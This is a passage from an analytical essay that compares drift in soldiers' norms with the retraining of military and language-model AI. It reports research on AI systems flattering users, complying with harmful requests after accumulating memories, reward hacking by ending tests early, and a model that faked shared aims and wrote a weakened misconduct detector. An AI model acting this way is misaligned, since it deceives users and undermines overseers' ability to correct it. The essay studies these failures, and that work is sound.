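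A proper test would compare crews who live at home with similar crews who do the same work on deployment, but nobody seems to have done this. Larry Lewis, who studied a year of air strikes in Afghanistan for the US military, found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. This fits poorly with the view that living at home keeps crews careful. But his data are classified, and the difference could come from training, the targets or watching the ground through a camera.

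### Decompression and Battlemind

Armies have tried to manage the return home through decompression and other programmes, which researchers have studied more carefully than any other part of this subject. In what researchers call third-location decompression, British troops leaving Afghanistan spent a day or two in Cyprus, with beach time, entertainment, some alcohol and briefings about readjustment. Canadian troops leaving Kandahar spent about five days in Cyprus, also with briefings.

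Decompression delays contact with home. *Deployment-related mental health support*, a comparison of NATO and allied forces, describes programmes that rewarded troops and helped prepare them to deploy again or return to civilian life. They took place without family members, mostly soon after the troops left the war zone. A soldier decompressing in Cyprus was therefore still among the people he had served with. If his unit had come to accept abuse, he would have heard the same views there as on patrol.

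In a British study of 11,304 personnel, about 80% had been reluctant to take part in decompression, but 91% found it useful afterwards, according to *Returning home from a full-scale armed conflict*, a review of short programmes for returning troops. Canada's evidence also consisted mostly of participants' opinions. When Bryan Garber and Mark Zamorski evaluated the Canadian programme in 2012, most participants who answered questionnaires valued it. Without a comparison group, such answers can't show that decompression changed anything. They are also a poor guide to conduct, since soldiers in Iraq had rated their ethics training more highly in 2007 without behaving any better.

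Greenberg, Jones and colleagues' *Does structured post-deployment rest (third location decompression) improve the mental health of military personnel?* compared British personnel who had stopped for decompression on the way home with others who had gone straight home. The Ministry of Defence had not assigned people to the two groups at random, so the researchers estimated how likely each person was to have gone through decompression, given their background, and weighted the answers to make the groups more alike. In the full results, published in 2013, those who had gone through decompression reported fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and less harmful drinking, but they had readjusted to home life no better than the others. The benefits were greatest for people who had seen little or moderate combat.

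*The US framework for understanding, preventing, and caring for the mental health*, an American review, concludes that decompression did not help the British personnel who needed it most. It also cites what it considers the only rigorous study, an Australian one, in which a decompression stop at a third location did not reduce mental health problems. The review favours the American practice of holding sessions at the home base, where soldiers can see their families.

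The best evidence for the American approach comes from Battlemind, a US Army programme that teaches soldiers to adapt their combat habits to civilian life. Amy Adler, Paul Bliese and colleagues tested it in a trial published in 2009, with 2,297 soldiers just back from a year in Iraq. They randomly assigned whole platoons to ordinary stress education, a structured Battlemind group discussion, or Battlemind training in either small or large groups. Four months later, soldiers who had seen heavy combat reported fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress after any Battlemind session than after ordinary stress education. Those in the discussions and the small groups also slept better. The differences were modest, and the researchers lost touch with more than half of the soldiers before the follow-up.

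Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence than the British comparison, though on a narrower question. Every soldier in the trial had come home and attended some kind of session, so it shows that one kind of session worked better than another but can't show how coming home affects soldiers.

A British trial was less encouraging. In 2012 Kathleen Mulligan and colleagues reported on 2,443 personnel who had stopped in Cyprus on their way back from Afghanistan. Groups were randomly assigned to a British version of Battlemind or to the usual briefing, and about two thirds of the personnel answered questions some months later. The two arms of the trial did not differ in post-traumatic stress, general mental health or willingness to seek help, but fewer people in the Battlemind arm reported binge drinking. Battlemind may have had little to add because everyone had already had the stop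 in Cyprus.

These studies measured trauma symptoms, depression, sleep, alcohol use, stigma and readjustment, but not moral norms. *The impact of the military mission in Afghanistan on mental health* (Zamorski and Boulos, 2014) summarises the major Canadian studies of a mission that sent more than 40,000 people to Afghanistan. Those studies measured mostly the same things, plus brain injury and suicidality. Researchers could have asked soldiers, before and after they came home, whether they would report a comrade for killing a civilian, a question the US Army had been asking soldiers in Iraq since 2006.

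The Army used the letters of "Battlemind" to list combat habits, and paired each habit with the form it might wrongly take at home. "Targeted aggression", for example, is useful in war but may become "inappropriate aggression" towards a family. This is sensible advice for a soldier whose conduct in the war was lawful. But Battlemind treats combat habits as correct in the war zone, and was not designed to change what soldiers consider acceptable there. A soldier who had killed prisoners could follow all of its advice, become calmer at home, and still kill prisoners on his next tour.

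The case for rest is a little stronger. British guidelines limit how many months someone can spend deployed over several years, and *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*, a review, reports that this limit appears to protect against post-traumatic stress, psychological distress and severe alcohol problems. If poor mental health makes soldiers more likely to mistreat civilians, time off could reduce mistreatment, but the American surveys left that link uncertain.

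### The Calley verdict

All of this assumes that people at home hold the norm the soldiers have lost. In 1971 many Americans excused the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers had killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers on 16 March 1968. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 of them and sentenced him to life in prison. In a Gallup poll for *Newsweek* a few days after the verdict, 79% of respondents disapproved of it and 9% approved.

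Of those who objected to the verdict, 71% said that others shared the responsibility, which was true, and 20% said that what happened at My Lai was not a crime. Many objectors thus accepted the norm but did not want a junior officer to be the only one punished for breaking it. A few weeks later, Herbert Kelman and Lee Lawrence asked 989 Americans what they would do if ordered to shoot all the inhabitants of a village suspected of helping the enemy, including old men, women and children. About half (51%) said they would shoot, and 33% said they would refuse. Nobody knows how many of the 51% really would have shot, but they evidently felt able to tell an interviewer that they would.

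The six officers on the jury, five of whom had served in Vietnam, judged Calley more severely than the public did. President Nixon responded to the public anger within days by moving Calley from a military prison to his own apartment on the base, and Calley was free by the end of 1974. A soldier who followed the news could reasonably have concluded that civilians would forgive him more readily than officers would. The people who called Darby a traitor for exposing Abu Ghraib were also civilians, living near his home town.

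Yet the My Lai case reached a court because of a letter sent from home. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had tried to stop the killing, reported it to his superiors that day, and they covered it up. Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about it from friends who had. In March 1969, back in Arizona, he wrote a detailed letter to about 30 members of Congress and other officials, and the Army opened an investigation. Unlike Christopher Winfield's phone calls, the letter was a written record that named people and places, and it went to so many officials that one duty sergeant could not have ended the matter by doing nothing.

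### Evidence for the four mechanisms

The outside witness is the best supported of the four mechanisms, though the evidence comes from individual cases. Ridenhour's letter led to a conviction, and Winfield's father could have saved two lives if Beck had passed on what he heard. The mechanism works only if the witness learns what happened and reaches someone with authority who is willing to believe it, and most families never learn enough to try.

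Contact with home seems to remind soldiers of moral norms, but knowing the norm was not enough to make them act on it. Winfield and Sabrina Harman, the guard who wrote home from Abu Ghraib, both recognised the abuse as wrong while in contact with home, and both went on to take part. In the documentary, one soldier says his reactions changed after he returned. That change would matter more to his neighbours in America than to the Afghans his old unit met on its next tour.

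Rest has support from trials and cohort studies as a benefit to health, and nobody has shown that it improves conduct.

The effect of expected judgment is the hardest to assess because a soldier who holds back leaves no incident to study. The Kandahar killers staged their murders as combat, so they expected someone to judge them, but this led them to hide the killings and did not prevent them. They also needed to deceive Army investigators more than their families. The reaction to Calley's conviction suggests that soldiers could not always expect disapproval at home.

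The comparison with AI should therefore not assume that going home is enough to correct soldiers' norms. In the cases where outsiders corrected abuse, someone had given evidence to an authority that could act on it. An AI system's operators could arrange for that without giving the system anything like a home.

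## Ukraine's battlefield data and the retraining of military AI

Ukraine trains military AI on footage from the war it is fighting, and in 2026 it began letting companies from allied countries do the same. Most of the resulting models only recognise objects in video, so they aren't subject to the pressures that affected the guards at Abu Ghraib. They can still drift, because each new version learns from a record of what soldiers and earlier versions treated as targets.

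### What Ukraine opened

Ukrainians were collecting drone footage before they thought of training AI with it. OCHI, a non-profit system, began in 2022 by showing commanders the video from all nearby drones on one screen, and its staff later decided to keep the recordings. By December 2024 it held 2 million hours of video, according to the Reuters report *Ucrânia coleta dados de acervo de guerra para treinar modelos de IA* (Hunder, 2024). The defence ministry said its separate system, Avengers, detected 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

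Avengers Labs, the platform Ukraine opened in 2026, lets companies train their own models on data from the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes 5 million annotated frames (still images with the objects marked). Most come from DELTA, the network Ukrainian forces use to share video, intelligence and plans. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft such as Shahed attack drones. News summaries of a November report in The New York Times, including Slovo i Dilo's *Украина открывает союзникам доступ к более 5 млн видео с поля боя* (2026), give the figure as 5 million videos, which would be a far larger archive. The ministry's count is more likely to be right.

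A government resolution of March 2026 set the terms of access. It bars companies that have owners or managers tied to Russia, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. By September more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on the platform, and soldiers were using three of the resulting products in combat, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026). Britain became the first foreign partner and may send up to 12 companies. Denmark signed an access agreement in November, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents*. Companies pay nothing for the data but must license the software they build with it to the Ukrainian military.

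The first British competition is for models that keep working when a drone has little contact with its operator or with satellite navigation. Russian jamming makes this a sensible requirement. It also means the buyers want machines that can operate in isolation, whereas soldiers' isolation was an unwanted effect of where they served.

Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, on software from the American company Palantir. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. They use its visual and thermal images of aerial targets mainly to build drones that intercept other drones. This use is the easiest to justify, since a Shahed drone has nobody on board.

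Russia has announced a similar platform with more than 40 member organisations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and how the Russian military handles the data is not publicly known.

### From a drone's camera to a weapon

Suppose a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a tank. The video goes to DELTA, where detection software trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 such streams a month. The software marks the tank, a person verifies it, and the location reaches an artillery unit within seconds, according to Guillaume Ptak in The Washington Times. If a drone crew destroys the tank, it uploads its footage too. A team at the ministry then checks the hit with help from AI and awards points to the crew's unit, which can exchange them for new equipment (The Washington Times, 2025).

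Some of this footage later becomes training data. The ministry removes identifying details and delays the footage's release to protect soldiers still at the front, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Annotated frames of the tank might then go into a category such as "tanks in winter". A company building a tank-hunting drone selects thousands or tens of thousands of images of its target, but its engineers cannot view or download them. The company trains its model inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system, on servers outside Ukraine.

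During training, the model predicts which objects are in a frame and where they are. The training software compares each prediction with the annotation and adjusts the model's weights to bring later predictions closer to it. The software treats the annotation as correct even when it is wrong.

Developers judge the finished model by how often it raises false alarms and misses targets, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*. An executive at one company put false alarms at under 5%, but he was describing his own product, and the figure came from training. The company then loads the model into the drone's fire-control computer. The dataset's "tanks" category becomes a menu option, which a soldier selects before launching the drone to search for a tank.

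In a more common arrangement, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that full autonomy had not yet appeared on the battlefield. By November 2026 both armies had used small numbers of attack drones that needed no human confirmation, though most attack drones still required it. One such Russian drone killed three people in a southern Ukrainian city in July, according to the news site Головне в Україні. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister who oversaw Avengers Labs, has set up a fund to field a fully autonomous weapon in 2027.

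The ministry says its detection software finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. That total cannot include targets that neither the software nor a person noticed, so the true share may be lower. The figure also doesn't measure how often the software marks something that is not a target.

### Where the learning happens

Retraining on a developer's computers or a secure platform is the only proposed method with good evidence of use in this war. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models that are trained on small datasets, run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. The companies need to retrain the models often because Russian forces keep changing their camouflage and decoys. The weights in the drone stay fixed between updates.

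Federated training would let units improve a shared model without handing over their footage. Each unit's computer trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server combines into the next version. Scaleout, a company that has worked with the Swedish Air Force, sells software for this. Scaleout's chief executive, Andreas Hellander, says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a disconnected unit keeps using its last approved model and stores its detections until the link returns, while training continues with the units that can still connect. He was describing his own company's product, and his account is not evidence that any army trains weapons this way in combat.

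Under Hellander's design, a machine does not change when it loses contact. The risk is in the shared model, which learns from units with a working connection. If units in the most heavily jammed sectors rarely connect, the next version will reflect conditions elsewhere, and those units will still receive it.

A weapon that kept learning in the field would come closest to a soldier learning from experience, but this is still a proposal. Developpez.com's *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers* describes a NATO-backed company whose models could update themselves on a drone without an internet connection. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that armed forces are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield. No public evidence shows that any fielded weapon does this. With no one on board to label its data, such a drone would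 have to learn from its own guesses or its operator's reactions. Because its model would change after testing, it would fire using a version no one had tested.

### How a model without values can drift

A recognition model has no norms, but the kinds of objects it marks as targets can change from one version to the next without anyone deciding to change them.

Labels are one way this can happen. If an annotator marks a man as infantry because a crew struck him, the label preserves the crew's decision even if it was wrong. Labels based on the judgement of the American drone crew over Uruzgan would have marked people stopping to pray as Taliban, and the Australian patrols' photographs of planted weapons would have entered a dataset as pictures of armed insurgents. Tanks are less of a problem because annotators can recognise them without relying on the crew's judgement. The ministry's description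 of Avengers Labs does not explain how annotators settle doubtful cases, or whether the frames include people who turned out to be civilians.

Failures are also missing from the data. The points scheme rewards verified hits, so a crew that holds fire because a figure might be a farmer earns nothing and has less reason to upload the video. A one-way attack drone stops filming when it explodes, and unless another drone is watching, nobody sees who was there. The ministry's reviewers have a reason to reject false claims, since the government provides equipment in exchange for points. But a reviewer can confirm that a strike hit a person without learning who the person was.

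The model's output then affects what it learns. People check the objects the software marks and have less reason to search the rest of the picture. Marked objects are more likely to be struck, filmed and labelled, and so to appear in the next dataset. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed that the same loop can arise in policing. Software that sends police to places with recorded crime, and then learns from the crime they find, can keep sending them to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rates are. Their remedy was to give less weight to incidents found where police were already likely to go. A military developer could do something similar, but only with a record of where the software had directed people's attention.

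There is no public evidence that Ukraine's models have drifted like this. Many of their targets are vehicles, people still check most strikes, and few civilians remain close to much of the front. The scarcity of civilians is reassuring only while the models are used in those areas.

The following figures are an illustration and describe no real system. Suppose that a cue, such as carrying a long object, is nine times likelier for a combatant than for a civilian. If a share p of the people in an area are combatants, the chance that someone showing the cue is a civilian is:

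(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + 9p)

| Combatants among people in the area | Chance that a person showing the cue is a civilian | Civilians per 1,000 people showing the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 70% | 4.5% | 45 |
| 30% | 20.6% | 206 |

A model trained in the 98% sector would learn to treat the cue as almost conclusive. If an army moved the model to the 70% sector, it would be just as confident but wrong about 20 times as often. The errors would increase because the population was different, even though the model's weights were the same and the cue was as informative as before.

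Retraining in the new sector should correct this if the labels are right. But suppose crews strike all 1,000 people who show the cue and annotators record every one as a combatant. The 45 civilians among them are now labeled as combatants, so the model's measured error falls to zero and the next version treats the cue as proof that someone is a combatant. NASA's engineers made a comparable mistake with the shuttle's seals.

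Real models use many cues at once, and engineers can adjust them for a known change in the population without retraining. But the adjustment requires an estimate of the number of civilians, which an army may not have for a place it has just entered.

Ukraine's battlefield data are already being used outside Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, warns that a system trained on Russian equipment in Ukrainian landscapes might not recognise Iranian missile launchers in a desert. Her concern is accuracy, but the people near a target can also differ from place to place. One British pilot project uses Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic cables that sense people approaching a military site. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* says the project will protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors". The cables carry no weapon, but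 almost everyone who walks past a British base is a civilian.

### Rules for a system that has changed

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The version issued in January 2023 requires new testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, including when machine learning causes the change. Engineers must run regression tests, which repeat earlier checks on the new software, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Senior officials must also review the weapon again if its algorithms, targets or intended operating environment change substantially, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

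Much depends on what counts as a substantial change. A model that developers retrain every few weeks may change only slightly each time. If testers compare each version only with the previous one, every update could pass even though the twentieth version differs greatly from the one officials approved. Comparing every version with the approved one would reveal the accumulated change. Testers would need a fixed set of images for this, because a test set drawn from the latest battlefield labels would drift along with the model.

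International law leaves a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its own policy requires legal reviews. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again after modifying it. The guide predates weapons that developers retrain routinely, and neither it nor the protocol specifies when retraining makes a weapon new.

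Ukraine's agreements with its partners add few safeguards. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is not legally binding and promises "joint assurance" of AI models without defining it. The Avengers Labs licence contains no separate human rights clause, according to summaries of The New York Times' report. Ukrainian officials expect governments that receive access to ensure compliance with the Geneva Conventions. Oleksandra Matviichuk, whose Center for Civil Liberties shared the 2022 Nobel Peace Prize, wants Ukraine to be especially careful with countries that do not accept a duty to hand over war crimes suspects to the International Criminal Court, and names the United States as one.

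The Pentagon has meanwhile decided to update its models faster. Its head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy in January 2026 that sets a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is a greater risk than using models that do not fully follow their users' intentions (imperfect alignment). The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The 30-day target mainly concerns general-purpose models bought from companies, so it does not by itself shorten the testing of a drone's target recogniser. But Directive 3000.09 is also department policy, so the Pentagon could loosen the directive's retesting rules without asking Congress.

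These rules cover restraint less well than accuracy. Counting false alarms partly tests restraint, because a model that mistakes a tractor for a tank fails on both. But a soldier with his hands up, whom the law forbids attacking, is still infantry, so a model that marks him as infantry has scored a correct detection. The CSIS study opens with a captured Russian soldier who recalled seeing only drones until he surrendered, so drones can be expected to encounter surrendering soldiers.

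Directive 3000.09 requires more than the tests reported for Avengers Labs. Designers must minimise unintended engagements, and a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its set limits must stop or request operator input. Still, a regression test could confirm that the abort command works without detecting that the new version marks doubtful figures as infantry more often. Testing for this would require scenes where the right action is to hold fire, labelled by people who had no part in the strikes. Footage of verified hits could not supply these scenes, because they would have to show people whom crews had decided not to attack.

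## AI systems that learn from users and from their own experience

Learning can change more of a language model's behaviour than a target recogniser's, because a language model gives advice, carries out tasks and refuses requests, while a target recogniser only marks targets. No public study seems to have followed a military language model learning from real operations. The closest evidence comes from a commercial chatbot and from laboratory experiments.

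### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the reward signals used to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The existing signals covered matters such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the ratings were useful, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

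OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

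The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of each user and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But an experiment supports OpenAI's suspicion of user feedback. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated biased users, trained models on the responses those users preferred, and found that the models became less honest.

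Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, which gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was likely to favour sycophancy too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that these testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but none about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

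The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and some complained that the model had become too eager to please. By Sunday OpenAI saw the problem too. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A single faulty update is an imperfect example of norm drift, which is gradual. It resembles drift in that nobody at OpenAI had decided that flattery was acceptable, and the company's written guidelines for its models discouraged it throughout. Users gave the ratings that rewarded flattery and also made the complaints that helped correct it. Someone might approve of one agreeable answer and still object to a model that agreed with everything, so the complaints contained information that the ratings did not.

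OpenAI could reverse the change quickly only because it had kept the old version and could replace the new one everywhere. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but users can also be satisfied with a model that flatters them. OpenAI later promised to block a release when testers have doubts, even if the measurements look good, which deals more directly with what went wrong.

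### Self-training and memory

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's staff chose the reward and approved the new version. A self-improving agent can change with less supervision. Shao and colleagues trained two small models on coding problems that the models made themselves, a method called Absolute Zero, and the models became less safe. The researchers found the same loss of safety in models that other developers had already trained with this method, and in a larger model trained on planning tasks in invented environments.

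Another agent, built to operate a computer, chose its training exercises based on its recent failures. Before this training it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites. A plausible reason is that the training rewarded completing tasks but never refusing them, so nothing in it maintained the refusals. Extra safety training only partly repaired the loss, raising one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

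The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software repairs three times, summarising what had worked after each attempt. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these notes in its context. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of the requests and complied with 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and produced successful harmful code for 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases it apparently neither refused nor succeeded, so it may have been willing to attempt more requests than the 20.6% it completed.

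A second memory experiment tested whether models would take shortcuts that had earned high ratings in the past. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, several leading models chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the user or the business. In one medical case, the history led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassure a patient who had been shot and to suggest deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories to favor the shortcut, so the results show how easily memory can mislead a model, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

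They therefore also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and let it build its own memory. Its answers to ten test questions stayed about as safe until round 60, when they abruptly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This was a short test of one agent, but the sequence resembles the first time shuttle damage was accepted, when one apparent success set a precedent. An operator who checked such an agent every few months could easily miss the change.

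The researchers then told the agents to treat memories as references, not rules. The coding agent's rate of successful harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still well above its original level.

An agent can also become less safe because of how it organises its work. Shao and colleagues used software to search for the arrangement of steps that solved the most coding problems. The winning arrangement, which looked harmless, generated three answers and chose among them. When the request was for harmful code, the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

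### Later tests of agent memory

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Harbin Institute of Technology and elsewhere, asked whether memories of harmless work could have the same effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, they gave seven models memories of ordinary web tasks or household chores and then tested them with harmful instructions. All seven carried out more of these instructions than before. When agents kept adding to their memories during use, the rate at which they carried out harmful instructions rose early and stayed high, and safety declined further in runs of over 800 steps.

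A longer prompt can impair a model whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o's rate of harmful compliance on web tasks was 37% originally, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. Agents also became less safe when they retrieved more memories at a time. These results are good evidence that the content of the memories caused the increase in harmful compliance. The researchers concluded that the memories contained information about how to complete tasks but nothing about when to stop.

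Part of the rise in unsafe behaviour may reflect greater skill. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that in some of them the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously bungled. In the household tests, these cases made up between 18% and 39% of the switches, depending on the model. They should not count as a loss of restraint, because the agent had earlier avoided harm only through incompetence.

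Liu and colleagues repeated the 40-case experiment on 11 newer models. Some of these researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. Ten of the models became less safe, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers with or without memory.

| Test | Model | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests (Shao and colleagues) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.6% | 20.6% |
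| Harmful web tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 37% | 50% |
| Harmful web tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 23% |
| Customer-service cases (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Customer-service cases (Liu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Claude's perfect score shows that the shortcut is avoidable, but the model is not immune. Its record with web tasks got worse after it accumulated harmless memories, and in another of Liu and colleagues' tests, it accepted 86% of downloaded software projects that contained hidden malicious code.

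The customer-service figures rest on only about ten cases. Shao and colleagues had seen no unsafe answers without memory, but in the sales cases most of the newer models gave unsafe answers 40% to 80% of the time even without it, so memory cannot fully explain the unsafe answers there.

The same team found less cause for concern when it let agents modify themselves while taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It cautiously concluded that self-modification might not have made the agents less safe. This suggests that learning from experience does not always erode safety, and that what the experience rewards may matter more than the amount of experience.

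### When cheating spreads

In these experiments, an agent became more likely to comply with harmful requests or take a rewarded shortcut. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming.

Programming exercises usually come with automatic tests, and a model earns its reward when the tests pass. It can earn the same reward by ending the program before the tests run, which developers call reward hacking. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about such tricks and then trained it in Anthropic's real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary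 criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it for help with code for their own safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

The researchers had not trained the model to do any of this. The usual explanation is that cheating often appears alongside dishonesty and ill will in the text from which a model first learns. If training then rewards cheating that the instructions forbid, it may strengthen the dishonesty and ill will as well as the cheating. Researchers call the result emergent misalignment.

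Further training on human ratings only partly removed the problem. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in programming work, so an inspector who only chatted with it would have found nothing wrong, much as a family might find nothing wrong with a soldier at home.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating spread much less to other behaviour. Strict warnings against cheating increased the spread. The researchers' theory is that a model that cheats with permission is following its instructions, so rewarding it does not also reward disobedience or deceit. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

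*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the study with four openly available models. All of them learned to cheat in most conditions, but this did not consistently lead to wider misconduct. The worst run averaged about 15% across the misconduct tests, though it scored 71% on one in which the model could frame a colleague. The largest model changed little and in one setting became better behaved. Learning to cheat does lead to wider misconduct in some models, but these results give no reason to think that it will make every model malicious.

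Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect when they trained a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the model cheated almost every time and had become more prone to misconduct elsewhere. Other copies, trained with a sentence saying that cheating "is considered aligned behavior in this case", also cheated, but scored about as well on the misconduct tests as copies that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such permission, so the benefit may depend on the model or the exact wording.

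Jose and Stastny then asked whether a model could learn the permission in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model defended this view under questioning and even in debate. Yet when it learned to cheat, it became more prone to misconduct than the models that had received no permission. On a scale where higher is worse, its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The model's stated view therefore poorly predicted how later training would change it. The researchers suspect that the documents also strengthened the link between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model, and a larger or better set of documents might work.

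Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, propose that permission may work because adding almost any distinctive sentence during training ties the bad behaviour to that sentence, so that the behaviour seems to vanish when testers leave the sentence out. If so, part of the misconduct is dormant, and a similar phrase could bring it back once the system is in use. In separate work on inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect and that it could be hard to choose an effective prompt in advance.

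### Permission and permissive commanders

Despite this result, permissive commanders may still be to blame for misconduct. At Abu Ghraib, officials approved stripping prisoners, and guards went on to beat and sexually assault them. This suggests that an army would not limit the spread of misconduct by authorising rough treatment instead of forbidding it.

The training experiments permitted cheating on a programming exercise. The cheating itself hurt nobody, and the researchers cared only about what else the model learned. In a prison, the permitted act is itself harmful, and prisoners would still be beaten if a commander authorised beatings to protect his soldiers' general character. Permission also did not stop the cheating in the experiments, and Jose and Stastny note that it can make a model learn to cheat faster.

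Command permissiveness also differs from the researchers' method of telling the model openly that a particular trick was allowed. On Tier 1A and in Uruzgan, the prohibition stayed in force while interrogators or patrol commanders rewarded people for breaking it. Both cases are closer to the training runs with strict warnings, which rewarded the model for doing what its instructions forbade and produced the most misconduct.

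Jose and Stastny's invented documents resemble a military unit's culture more than an order, because they taught a general belief that rule-breaking is respectable, and that belief did not stop the misconduct from spreading.

The comparison can only be suggestive, because soldiers have a conscience and fear punishment, and nobody has run such an experiment on them. But it gives a reason to distrust rules that an organisation rewards people for breaking. An army could enforce such rules or change what it rewards, and it wouldn't have to permit abuse to do either.

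### The divergence penalty

Permission tries to limit what a model learns from a bad reward. The usual tether limits how far any reward can move it. Developers subtract a penalty when the model being trained departs from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training tries to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

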